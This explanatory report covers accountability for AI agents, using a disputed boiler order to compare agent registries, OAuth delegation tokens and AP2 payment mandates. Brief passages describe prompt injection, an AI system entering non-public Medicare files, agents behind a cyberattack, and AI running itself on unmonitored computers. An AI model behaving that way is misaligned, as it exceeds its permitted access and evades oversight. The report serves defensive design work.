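The ID contains a unique string and either a set of attributes or links to them. Chan and colleagues sort the attributes into four kinds: how the instance has behaved, such as earlier incidents; what it is, such as test results for the underlying system; its context, such as its standing instructions and stored memory; and its relations to other instances, such as the one that created it. Some attributes describe only this instance, while others describe a whole version of the product. The heating firm would care most about earlier incidents, such as the same user's agents ordering goods that nobody paid for.

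Chan and colleagues allow access to differ between parties. A website or another agent would receive the ID during the interaction, while an auditor or regulator could obtain it afterwards. They think that adding the user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, and that perhaps only public authorities should be able to read it. So the firm might receive a valid ID without learning who ordered the boiler.

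An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. An attacker could alter it in transit, forge a new one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against forgery. The issuer has to bind the ID to each message the agent sends so that it can't be used for another agent. Standards for labelling the origin of images and text already do something similar. The recipient still has to trust whoever wrote the ID, because a signature proves only who wrote it and the contents could be false.

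Chan and colleagues expect much of the pressure to adopt such IDs to come from the companies that give agents access to services. A payment company could limit how many requests it accepts from an agent without an ID. A website could let agents with IDs skip the puzzles that keep bots out. Their precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which became normal without a central enforcer because browser makers, search engines and others pushed for it. Chan and colleagues would still let agents without IDs use services, and they recommend only limited experiments for now.

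These incentives suit large platforms. A firm with four employees has no stream of requests to slow down, so its only sanction is to turn away a customer who may be genuine. It would benefit from IDs mainly if larger companies had already made them common.

### A number plate for agents

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design centred on the responsible person. The design came out of an August 2026 workshop where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry discussed what AI agents would need to be accountable.

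To get an identifier, an agent would have to register with a third party and tie itself to a principal. The identifier is pseudonymous, so it reveals nobody's name. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a number plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the right office find the owner. Unlike a number plate, though, these identifiers are "pairwise", with a different one for each relationship. The heating firm and a plumber could not compare identifiers to discover that they had the same customer.

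The registry would also hold a profile of the agent. The standard entries would be the models and provider behind the agent, the legal person for whom it ultimately acts, and the agent's authority, including who granted it. Other entries, such as the agent's purpose, would depend on the trade. Counterparties could choose to ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or, if the agent permits it, ask for particular entries. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release it only through legal process after the agent had caused harm.

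Suppose the boiler email carried such an identifier, and the firm confirmed that the identifier existed before buying the boiler. On the agreed day, the homeowner tells the fitter that she ordered nothing and sends him away. Hadfield and colleagues describe the parts of the system but not a lookup procedure, which could run as follows.

1. The firm sends the registry the identifier and the original email. The registry checks that it issued this identifier for dealings with this firm, and that the agent's digital signature matches the email.
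2. The firm asks for the entry on authority. The agent's profile permits this, and the entry reads: heating equipment and installation, up to 3,500 euros, granted by the principal. The order was for 4,000.
3. The firm asks who the principal is. The name is in escrow, so the firm has to apply to a court and show that it has suffered a loss.
4. The court orders the release of the name. If it is the homeowner's, her own agent placed the order, whether or not she knew. If it is a stranger's, somebody has used her name and address, and the firm has found a person whom it could never have traced from the email.

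The firm can use the lookup to find out whom to sue, but not whether it would win. If the name is the homeowner's, it is still unsettled whether an order 500 euros over her limit binds her. The profile also doesn't show whether she approved this particular order, because it records only who gave the agent its general authority. Applying to a court may also cost more than a small firm wants to spend over a 4,000-euro boiler. The firm would have done better to read the entry on authority before it bought anything. That takes far less effort than a lawsuit, but it is possible only if the agent's owner lets strangers read the entry.

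The design needs no new law or public authority to start, and Hadfield and colleagues think industry could begin with existing standards. This makes it easier to launch but means registration would be voluntary at first. The main privacy objection is that the registry would hold a sensitive record of who deals with whom.

### Copies, front companies and agents that never register

Number plates work for cars partly because a car stays one car, whereas an agent can split into two versions, run as a thousand identical copies or merge with another agent. If the homeowner's agent copies itself to compare prices and the copy orders the boiler, the firm needs to know that both belong to her. Chan and colleagues would link the ID of each new instance to that of the instance that created it. Hadfield and colleagues want any system to track an agent's ancestry and permissions, and to work for agents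 that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years.

Tying every copy to the same principal mostly settles who answers, because it then matters little which copy sent the email. Somebody still has to track limits across copies, since two copies that separately apply the same 4,500-euro limit can together spend 9,000. Records of very short-lived agents have to outlast the software, since the agent will be gone long before the fitter arrives. Chan and colleagues leave open how long IDs should remain available and point to banks, which must keep records for set periods.

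Front companies are a harder problem. Hadfield and colleagues want the profile to name the ultimate legal person behind an agent, but a company is a legal person too. A fraudster could register an agent to a company with no assets, and the firm's lookup would identify only a company that couldn't pay. The registry could demand proof of who owns the company, or require insurance or a deposit, though each check would add cost for honest users. The workshop's proposal does not specify which checks a registry should make.

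Some lawmakers would give the software, or at least a company built around it, its own legal existence. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a kind of company that humans create and own but only agents operate, and a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026. A counterparty could sue such a company for breach of contract, which would fill the gap that agency law leaves. But the counterparty could recover only what the company can pay, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might use this legal status to shift liability away from themselves. They doubt that accountability requires it, since existing law already reaches the people and companies behind an agent.

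Some agents never register. Criminals will avoid a registry if they can, and Hadfield and colleagues also worry about AI systems that might run themselves on poorly monitored computers with no human principal. Investigators traced the agents behind a 2026 cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face to OpenAI, but future attackers may be harder to find. Hadfield and colleagues reply that services can require an ID where the danger is greatest, such as for opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials, much as a person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

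This reply is convincing for banks but much less so for email, which anyone can send. The heating firm could treat a missing ID as a warning sign only if most honest customers' agents had one, and hardly any do now. Until most do, a registry would mainly help when honest people's agents make mistakes. Those cases are probably common enough to justify a registry, but it would do little at first against fraudsters, who are the strongest reason for a counterparty to worry about who is behind an order.

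### What official bodies ask for

Official bodies agree that a human or a company must answer for what an agent does, but they say much less about whether the person dealing with the agent should learn who answers for it.

Australia's parliamentary Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) summarises Recommendation 22 as saying that where an agent carries out a task for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. Applied to the boiler, this points to the homeowner. If "accountable" includes having to pay, the recommendation would rule out an outcome where nobody is liable because the software exceeded her limit. It is one of more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet, according to Dynamic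 Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

Neely argues that in a dispute the other side will ask who authorised the deal and within what limits, and that the agent's own explanation of what it did will be weak evidence. He therefore recommends that businesses keep proper records once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer, though he considers a chat log sufficient for lesser tasks. Proper records would help the heating firm only after it had found the right person to ask for them.

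A separate Australian review followed an incident in which an AI system entered non-public Medicare files. The review proposed requiring companies to report misaligned AI behaviour and raised possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harm, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). These measures concern what companies owe the state and would benefit a counterparty only indirectly.

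Singapore has a Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the framework holds the organisations and humans responsible for an agent accountable for its actions, even when these emerge from interactions that nobody programmed in advance. Organisations should divide responsibilities between themselves and the other companies involved in supplying and running the agent. The framework also calls for a robust system of identities and permissions, but as a way for an organisation to limit what its agents can reach. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, MDDI, the ministry behind the framework, describes it as a "living document" and invites feedback, so a duty towards counterparties could still be added.

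Cybersecurity agencies from the United States and five allied countries published joint guidance on agentic AI on 1 May 2026. The technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, found that the guidance does not fully resolve who is accountable for autonomous systems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

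In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility for preventing harm to lie with whoever is best able to prevent it. The report is about AI in general, but if a software fault caused a boiler order to go over the limit, its reasoning would make the provider responsible, while Australia's Recommendation 22 would make the homeowner responsible. The two are compatible if the homeowner has to pay the firm and can then recover the money from the provider. The firm would need only her name to make its claim, and it would be up to her to pursue the dispute over the faulty software.

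## What it is allowed to do: credentials that carry authority and limits

Once the heating firm has the homeowner's name, it knows whom to bill, but not whether her agent may spend 4,000 euros on a boiler. Her limit is in her instructions to the agent, which the firm cannot see. A delegation credential is a digitally signed statement that a named principal has given an agent stated powers. A counterparty can check it, so the firm would see the limit before buying any parts.

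### Why a shared password hides the agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as confirming who somebody is, and authorisation as determining what that person may do. When the homeowner logs in to an online shop for heating parts with her password, she authenticates herself. The shop then authorises her to order parts and see her own invoices, but not anyone else's.

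In delegation, the homeowner lends the agent some of her powers and the agent uses them under its own identity, so the shop can see both who is acting and for whom. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) contrasts this with impersonation, where one party receives another's rights and becomes indistinguishable from it.

An agent that logs in with its principal's password is impersonating her. The shop sees an order from the homeowner's account, with no sign that an agent placed it or has a spending limit. The password gives the agent full access to the account, so it could change her delivery address or order ten boilers. Her 4,500-euro limit exists only in the agent's instructions. To shut the agent out, she has to change her password. If she later disputes an order, the shop's records won't show whether she or the agent placed it.

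*Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes giving agents logins as already common, both at home and at work. It treats consumers as the harder case. A company can give its own agents separate identities, but a shop has little control over its customers' agents, and people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. The heating firm has a similar problem if the agent writes from the homeowner's own email account without a label.

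### Three tokens instead of a password

For nearly two decades, people have used OAuth on the web to give software limited access without sharing a password. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) points out that anyone who has let an app read their calendar has probably used it.

Suppose a calendar service needs to read a traveller's bookings from an airline. The service sends her to a login page that the airline trusts. She logs in there and agrees that the service may read her bookings. The service then receives an access token, a string of characters that it presents to the airline with each request for her bookings. The service never receives her password, and the token gives access only to what she agreed to.

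OpenID Connect extends OAuth with information about who the user is. An OpenID provider, such as Google, checks the user's login and issues a signed ID token. A website that accepts Google's tokens can then let the user in without a separate password.

South and colleagues build on these systems because so many websites already use them. They keep the ordinary ID token and add two others.

| Token | What it contains | Who issues it | What the counterparty checks |
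|---|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the homeowner | Her OpenID provider | That it trusts this provider and the signature is valid |
| Agent ID token | An identifier for the agent and, if wanted, its abilities, known weaknesses and links to other AI systems | The OpenID provider where she registered the agent | That the agent making the request is the one described |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the agent's powers, an expiry date and a place to check for withdrawal | The homeowner, who signs it | That her signature is valid, the references match and the request is within the powers |

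To set this up, the homeowner logs in to her OpenID provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. She might notice little of this, because the company that offers the agent could register it in the background or even act as the OpenID provider itself.

The references in the delegation token can be hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a whole document that changes if anybody alters the document. Because the delegation token contains a hash of one particular agent ID token, the firm would notice if anybody attached the homeowner's permission to a different agent.

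Limits are optional in this design. A delegation token that specified no amount would still be valid, so the firm could not assume that an agent with a valid credential has a limit.

### A credential for the boiler

South and colleagues illustrate their design with use cases, including a browsing agent with a spending limit, but report no trial with real services. For the boiler order, a credential could look like this in plain language:

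| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | The homeowner, as described in her ID token |
| Agent | Agent 7731, as described in its agent ID token |
| Permitted purchase | One gas boiler for her home address, with installation |
| Limit | 4,500 euros in total, including tax |
| Passing work on | Allowed for requesting quotes, not for ordering |
| Valid | 7 to 21 December 2026 |
| Withdrawal | A web address where anyone can check whether she has withdrawn it |
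| Signature | The homeowner's |

Nobody at the firm would check this by hand. Its ordering software would have to do so, roughly as follows.

1. The software sees which OpenID provider issued the ID token and whether the firm trusts that provider. If the firm has never heard of it, the check ends here.
2. It uses the provider's public key to check the signatures on the ID token and the agent ID token.
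3. It checks the homeowner's signature on the delegation token and compares the hashes with the two other tokens.
4. It checks that agent 7731 signed this particular order. Otherwise, anyone who had received an earlier email from the agent could copy the credential and attach it to an order of their own.
5. It checks the date and asks whether the homeowner has withdrawn the credential.
6. It compares the order with the powers. The agent wants one gas boiler, installed at her address, for 4,000 euros, so the software accepts.

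The next day, the wholesaler tells the firm that it no longer stocks this model. The successor costs 4,700 euros with installation. The firm offers it, and the agent accepts by email. The signatures, identities and dates are still valid, but the price is now 200 euros over the limit. The software rejects the order and replies that the homeowner would have to issue a new credential.

Turning down the sale also protects the firm. Apparent authority depends on what the seller could reasonably believe, and a firm that has just read "4,500 euros" can hardly claim to have believed that the agent could spend 4,700. For an order within the limit, the credential helps the firm, because the homeowner signed it herself. South and colleagues expect such credentials to reduce the need to argue about apparent authority.

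However, the credential does not force the firm to refuse. South and colleagues acknowledge that when the other side has to enforce a limit, that side's reliability becomes a critical weakness. A careless seller might never read the field, and a greedy one might respond to it by charging 4,500 euros.

The credential also has to record the limit correctly. The homeowner will probably type something like "find me a new boiler, no more than 4,500 all in". South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate this into structured rules for her to review and correct. They would rely mostly on limits that ordinary software can check, such as which accounts, websites or files an agent may use. Software can also check an amount or an address, but not whether a boiler is suitable.

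The translation can go wrong. If the model doesn't count removing the old boiler as part of "all in" and the homeowner doesn't notice, every later check will enforce the wrong limit. An attacker could also obtain broader powers than she intended by hiding instructions in text that the model reads.

### How existing standards record that one party acts for another

The web already has an approved format for part of this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that maintains OAuth, published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) in 2020. The standard lets software trade one token for another, for example when a service needs to call another service on a user's behalf.

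The homeowner's agent could send one token representing her and another representing itself to an authorisation server, which issues tokens. The server checks both and may issue a new token that names the homeowner and the agent. If the agent sends only the homeowner's token, the new token can only let the agent impersonate her, and the recipient will think it is dealing with her. A related entry, "may_act", can specify in advance who may act for her, so the server can reject an agent she never named.

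The new token names the homeowner as its subject and the agent in an entry called "act", for actor. If the agent has passed the work to a second program that collects prices, the central part of the token might look like this:

```
"sub": "homeowner@example.com",
"scope": "quotes",
"act": {
  "sub": "price-checker.example.net",
  "act": { "sub": "boiler-agent.example.net" }
}
```

The token names the homeowner as its subject, the price checker as the current actor, and the boiler agent as an earlier actor. A shop that receives the token must base its access decision on the main entries and the current actor. Jones and colleagues make earlier actors "informational only", so the shop can record that the boiler agent started the chain but may not refuse access for that reason.

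The format does not require the token to show a counterparty whether the actor is an AI. In the standard's example, the actor is "admin@example.com", which could be a person or a program. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to classify actors. Another proposal, submitted to the IETF in July 2026, addresses platforms that run many agents at once under a single identifier, where a service can identify the platform calling it but not the agent.

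The "scope" entry is also crude. It is a list of words such as "email" or "profile", which suits access to a mailbox better than a spending limit. A later standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can describe a permission in detail, including an amount and a payee. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on limiting what agents can do, reports that the newer protocols connecting agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), have standardised only coarse scopes. MCP's July 2026 authorisation rules build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

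### Shrinking powers along a chain of agents

When an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive only the power it needs, and never more than the agent has. The homeowner's agent may spend 4,500 euros. If her credential allowed it, the agent might let a price-checking sub-agent request quotes but spend nothing, and let another spend up to 150 euros by Friday to have the old boiler collected. Neither sub-agent could pass on more power than it had received.

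Outsiders often cannot check whether anyone has followed this principle. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, explains that ordinary tokens carry a set of powers fixed when they are issued. When tokens pass through several parties, often only the issuer's policy prevents a later token from granting more powers than an earlier one. A heating firm that receives the last token has to trust that the issuer followed its policy, though the firm may never have dealt with that issuer.

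Cryptography can build the narrowing into the token itself. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that uses macaroons, tokens whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them. The issuer computes a code from the token and a secret key. When the agent adds "no purchases", it computes a new code from the old code and the restriction, and passes on only the new one. The price checker can't work backwards to the old code, so it can't remove the restriction. The issuer can check the token by repeating the calculation with its secret key. The heating firm doesn't have that key, so it would still have to ask the issuer to check a macaroon.

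South and colleagues suggest another safeguard for agents that instruct each other in ordinary language. Before work starts, the sub-agent restates its powers in structured form, for example "request quotes for gas boilers; no orders; no payments", and the principal or the first agent approves and records the restatement. This would catch many misunderstandings, though a user who has to approve every restatement may soon stop reading them.

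Permission for one step also doesn't cover the next. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant may read certain records to write a report, but that permission doesn't let it send them to anyone. The homeowner's agent might need her gas bills to work out what size of boiler she needs, but have no permission to forward them to the heating firm.

### Withdrawing a credential

The homeowner can end her agent's powers by letting the credential expire or by withdrawing it early. She doesn't need to notify anyone when it expires, because the token contains the expiry date, but early withdrawal works only if the counterparty checks whether the credential has been withdrawn.

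Chains make withdrawal harder. Under RFC 8693, a new token has no lasting link to the tokens it came from. If the homeowner withdraws her agent's token at five past ten, a price checker with a separate token valid until eleven may be able to keep working for another 55 minutes. Developers can build a system that passes withdrawals down the chain, but the standard does not require it. The simplest remedy is to make tokens short-lived. One sample token in the standard lasts for a minute and another for an hour.

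Two people may also have authorised the same sub-agent. If a homeowner and her father both use a program to arrange a fitter's visit, it should keep working for him after she withdraws her permission. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that treats delegations as a network and cuts individual links. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission leads to it.

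None of these methods can undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email. If the firm checked the credential at ten and ordered the boiler at half past, withdrawing the credential at eleven is too late to prevent the purchase. Zhou and Zhang see the same problem with queued messages, which may go out after the person has changed her mind. A counterparty should therefore check the credential again just before committing to anything expensive.

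### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Some IETF documents carry much more weight than others. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and each version expires after six months. A working group may adopt a draft and revise it, and the draft becomes a standard only after public review and formal approval. RFC 8693 has completed this whole process, although its label, "Proposed Standard", sounds tentative.

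Unapproved drafts can sound just as official. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) is an individual draft from one company, Nomotic. It binds nobody and expires on 22 November 2026. The draft requires every request from an agent to carry an identifier for the agent's accountable owner, and it directs services to refuse any request without one. These rules would answer several of the heating firm's questions.

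| Standing | Work | What it offers a counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| Approved standards | OpenID Connect | Who logged in |
| | OAuth token exchange | Who is acting, and for whom |
| | Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed powers, such as an amount |
| Working-group drafts (as of July 2026) | WIMSE formats for software identity | Proof of which running program is calling |
| Individual drafts | McGuinness's actor profile | What kind of actor it is |
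| | *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* | Powers that only shrink, across organisations |
| Research proposal | South and colleagues' three tokens | Person, agent and powers together |

The approved standards do not yet provide an agreed credential for the boiler order. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 allows a chain of actors but has no common rules for preserving, disclosing or validating one. Their individual draft offers six alternatives, some of which show the recipient only part of the chain.

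The IETF's OAuth working group has spent much of the year deciding what to do with such proposals. The minutes of its online meeting on 1 June record somebody asking "Is it way too early?" and note that several people were using the acronym AIP for different things. The group held more online meetings in September and October. Flanagan, a digital identity consultant who follows the group, cautions that discussing a proposal does not mean the group has accepted it.

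WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is the IETF group that works on how running programs prove their identity to each other. A presentation to the group in June argued that agents are just another kind of program and that the IETF should combine existing standards instead of inventing new ones, according to the IETF's minutes. In July the group was still revising its main drafts and hoped to finish one of them before November. One participant suggested using WIMSE inside an organisation's own systems and OAuth outside them, according to the IETF's notes on the July meeting. Under that arrangement, the heating firm would mostly deal with OAuth.

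Both groups met in San Francisco in November at IETF 127, the organisation's latest general meeting. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that they held a joint session on whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. She adds that a service can verify an agent's permission without learning who gave it. A credential could then prove permission for up to 4,500 euros without naming the homeowner, although a firm that needs to send a bill and a fitter would still want the name.

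The same meeting included an exploratory session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). The IETF uses such sessions to judge whether a topic deserves a working group. Kühlewind (2026) argued in May that existing logs and permission systems each capture only part of what happens when agents work across several organisations. Investigators therefore struggle to establish who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed. The IETF declined this first request for a session in July. AUDIT is mainly about records for later examination, so it would help a court or an insurer more than a firm that has to decide today.

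The OpenID Foundation, which publishes OpenID Connect, has other specifications that could be used with these tokens. One from its AuthZEN project defines how a program checks with a separate system whether an action is allowed. IDPro's *Assembly Required* describes a draft that combines existing standards for agents and can accommodate AuthZEN. The draft's supporters also think the Foundation's earlier work on communicating changes in risk could help when a permission has to change during a task.

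In the United States, NIST (2026) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of them, but in November the project page of its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described a "potential" project and invited further comments. The work aims to help organisations run their own agents securely. A consumer's agent that writes to a small firm is at the edge of that scope. NIST describes the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, as still at an early stage in its work on tying agents to their users.

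The EU may have a place to store such credentials before it agrees on what they should contain. A 2024 regulation requires member states to offer people a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official proofs of identity and other documents, by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar wallet for businesses. The heating firm could use a wallet to verify the homeowner's identity, so it wouldn't have to judge an unfamiliar OpenID provider. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 suggest that the wallet could also hold the agent's authorisations, but sellers and agent providers would still need a common format for authorisations such as "one gas boiler, up to 4,500 euros".

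### What a valid credential leaves open

Suppose the agent orders a boiler that is too small for the house. The order is for one gas boiler, delivered to the right address, under the limit and before the expiry date, so it passes every check. The credential proves that the agent was allowed to buy a boiler, but it doesn't show whether the agent understood which one the homeowner needed.

Including information about an agent's abilities in its credentials can help a little. South and colleagues imagine an agent that assists a doctor but can process only text. A patient portal gives it the full record, including a specialist's video assessment, and the agent makes a recommendation without having seen the video. If the agent's credentials had listed this weakness, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video. This works only for weaknesses that somebody knew about and wrote down.

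A credential can't show that a limit was sensible either. If the homeowner typed 45,000 euros by mistake and missed the error when she reviewed the rules, the firm would see a valid limit of 45,000. Her signature shows only that somebody used her key, and that may have been her son if he has her unlocked phone.

The credential does not show how much the agent has already spent, so two firms could check it within the same minute and each accept an order for 4,000 euros. The same problem arises when copies of an agent each apply the same limit. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the identity company ChainIT, proposes that a central system reserve the money before it authorises a payment, so that two requests cannot use the same budget. This would solve the problem, but every seller would then depend on that system, because the credential alone would no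 longer be enough.

The credential also doesn't show whether anyone is watching the agent. The homeowner could sign it on 7 December and not read another message from her agent until the 21st. During that time, the firm's software could check every hour whether the credential was still valid, and every check would pass.

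## Whether a person approved this action

A credential can show the heating firm that an order is within the homeowner's limit, but not whether she has seen the order. She may have read and confirmed it a minute ago, or she may only have set the limit last week. This matters to the firm because a customer who has just confirmed a particular boiler is less likely to send the fitter away than one who first hears of it when he arrives.

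### Four things an agent might call approval

Approval in the strict sense applies to one particular action, but people use the word for much more.

| What the homeowner did | Is "a human approved it" true? | What the firm could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| She read this order, with its model and price, and confirmed it | Yes | She wanted this boiler at this price |
| She confirmed limits, such as one gas boiler for up to 4,500 euros, and the agent picked an offer that fits | Yes, of the limits | She wanted a boiler like this, and the agent chose this one |
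| She did not reply when the agent told her at nine that it would order at noon unless she objected | No | She could have stopped the order, if she saw the message |
| She heard about the order only after the agent had placed it | No | She may notice a mistake in time to cancel |

An agent could truthfully write "my user approved this" in either of the first two cases, though only the first is approval in the strict sense. In the second, the homeowner has given the agent authority, but nobody has yet considered this particular boiler.

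The difference matters when something comes up that the limits did not mention. Suppose the boiler is a floor-standing model that would take up the space where her washing machine stands. If she confirmed the exact order, the firm can reasonably assume she knows what she is getting. If she confirmed only a price and a type of boiler, the firm would do well to phone her before buying anything.

Silence is weak evidence of approval because the firm cannot tell a customer who read the message and had no objection from one who never saw it. A longer period for objections would help, but customers with failing boilers need a replacement quickly. Notifying the customer afterwards involves no consent, but it is still useful while the firm can return the new boiler to the wholesaler. It is nearly useless once the fitter has removed the old boiler.

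An informative disclosure would therefore specify what the person saw and when. It could say "The customer confirmed this order at 18:04 today" or "The customer set limits on 7 December and has not seen this order", neither of which is much longer than "approved by a human".

### How AP2 records approval

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is the clearest working example of a system that separates the first two cases. It is an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents. What the principal approved, either one exact purchase or a set of limits, is kept in a signed record called a mandate.

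The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

| Role | What it does | Who might fill it for the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product and carries out the purchase | The homeowner's agent |
| Trusted surface | Displays the purchase or the limits and obtains her consent | An app from her bank |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment after checking the mandate | Her bank or digital wallet |
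| Merchant | Sets the terms and checks that the agent may buy these items | The heating firm |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment and checks that it belongs to this purchase | The firm's payment company |

The trusted surface is a screen that must run entirely on ordinary software, which handles the same input the same way every time, with no language model involved. The merchant, the processor and the credential provider may use language models, but ordinary software must still perform their checks.

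AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers cannot yet prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, so AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the buyer's own agent. If that agent displayed the order, an attacker could make it show the homeowner one boiler and obtain her consent to another.

The screen does not protect her from a bad choice, because the agent still prepares what the screen displays. If a web page has tricked the agent into picking an overpriced boiler, the screen will describe that boiler accurately, and she has to notice for herself that it is overpriced.

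Every purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, for a card, the card network. A hash ties the two together, so nobody can use her payment mandate for a different purchase. Either mandate can be "closed", covering one exact purchase, or "open", setting limits.

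### The homeowner confirms the exact boiler

AP2 works only inside an online sales system, so the heating firm could not use it with a plain email. The firm would need software that can issue a signed offer. A firm with four employees would probably get that software from its payment company, which AP2 also allows to check mandates for the firm.

In the first mode, which AP2 calls "human present", the order would go like this:

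1. The agent asks the firm's system for the boiler with installation. The system returns the terms, including the price of 4,000 euros, and signs them. The firm has now committed itself to this offer.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for this offer and passes them to the homeowner's banking app.
3. The app displays the purchase. She confirms it with her fingerprint, and the app signs both mandates with her key.
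4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the firm. The firm's software checks the signature and confirms that the mandate refers to the offer it signed. It then starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks the payment mandate, and the firm and the processor return signed receipts.

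The firm can now verify that the homeowner's key signed the offer for this boiler at this price, and that nobody changed the offer between the firm's system and her screen. The fingerprint check also stops her son from confirming the purchase on her unlocked phone, unless the app accepts a passcode he knows. The payment mandate can set a later payment date, which suits a trade where customers pay when the work is done.

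### The homeowner confirms limits and leaves

In the second mode, "human not present", the homeowner signs open mandates on Monday evening. Before she signs, the agent has to state how it has interpreted her request, and she confirms this on the trusted surface. Her checkout mandate lists three acceptable boiler models and four local firms. Her payment mandate sets a maximum of 4,500 euros. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other software can use them.

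On Wednesday the agent finds one of the three models at the heating firm for 4,000 euros. The firm's system signs the offer as before, but this time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The firm checks that the homeowner's mandate permits this model and names this firm, and that she authorised the agent that signed the purchase.

The firm does not see her limit of 4,500 euros. The amount is in the payment mandate, and the credential provider checks it before releasing the payment token. The agent must also hide any part of the open mandates that a check does not need, so the firm does not learn which other models or firms she would have accepted. A seller cannot raise its price to match her limit, as it could with a credential that displays the amount. However, the firm has to trust the payment companies, who have their own reasons to do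 so, to check the price.

| What the firm wants to know | She signed the exact purchase | She signed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Whose key signed this order? | Hers | The agent's, under mandates she signed |
| Did she see this boiler at this price? | Yes, if the screen displayed it correctly | Not necessarily |
| Does the boiler fit what she allowed? | She confirmed this one | The firm compares it with her list |
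| Does the price fit? | She confirmed it | The payment side checks it |

The firm can tell from the signatures which of the two it has received. A bare "approved by a human" would hide this difference.

If the firm is unsure about an order the agent placed under limits, it can return an error that requires the homeowner to approve the exact purchase. For the floor-standing boiler, this would cost the firm less than a wasted visit by a fitter. But the agent then has to reach her, and she may buy from a competitor that didn't ask for approval. AP2 lets the seller decide whether to ask, because the seller knows better than a payment company which products customers tend to regret.

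AP2 also reduces the risk that an agent spends the same budget twice. After presenting an open mandate, the agent may not present it again unless it gets a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Software outside the language model has to enforce this rule. The payment companies may also refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. If they do not, a faulty agent could still order two boilers.

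The limits are fairly rigid. AP2's standard limit on items is a list of product numbers, so someone, in practice the agent, will have to turn a wish like "a boiler that suits my house" into a list of models before she signs. Developers can define other kinds of limit, but a seller's software must reject a mandate containing any limit it does not recognise.

### When the agent's provider signs

So far the homeowner has signed with her own key. AP2 also lets sellers keep a list of agent providers they trust and accept a provider's signature in place of the customer's. The provider shows her the purchase on its own screen, gets her consent and signs with its own key. It must prevent the agent from reaching that key or using it without the screen.

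The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is Google's companion set of rules for the rest of the purchase. Its *AP2 Mandates Extension* explains how an online shop would receive such a mandate. Under this arrangement, the shop trusts that the provider's signature "implies user consent". Under the alternative, a bank or card network has issued the customer a digital payment credential, and the shop checks a signature made with the customer's own key.

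Provider signatures are easier to introduce because customers need no new credential, but they are weaker evidence. The homeowner's signature shows the firm that someone used her key to approve the order, while the provider's signature shows only that the provider vouches for her approval. If the provider's screen has a fault, or an intruder gets the provider's key, the firm could receive valid mandates for orders that no customer has seen. A stolen provider key could expose every customer, while a stolen customer key would expose only one.

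The provider also has an interest in the outcome. AP2 allows one company to fill several or all of the five roles, so the company that built the agent may also run the screen, hold the key and store the customer's card. That company has a strong incentive to make confirming an order quick. A bank that issued the customer's credential has more reason to be careful, since it may have to handle her complaint.
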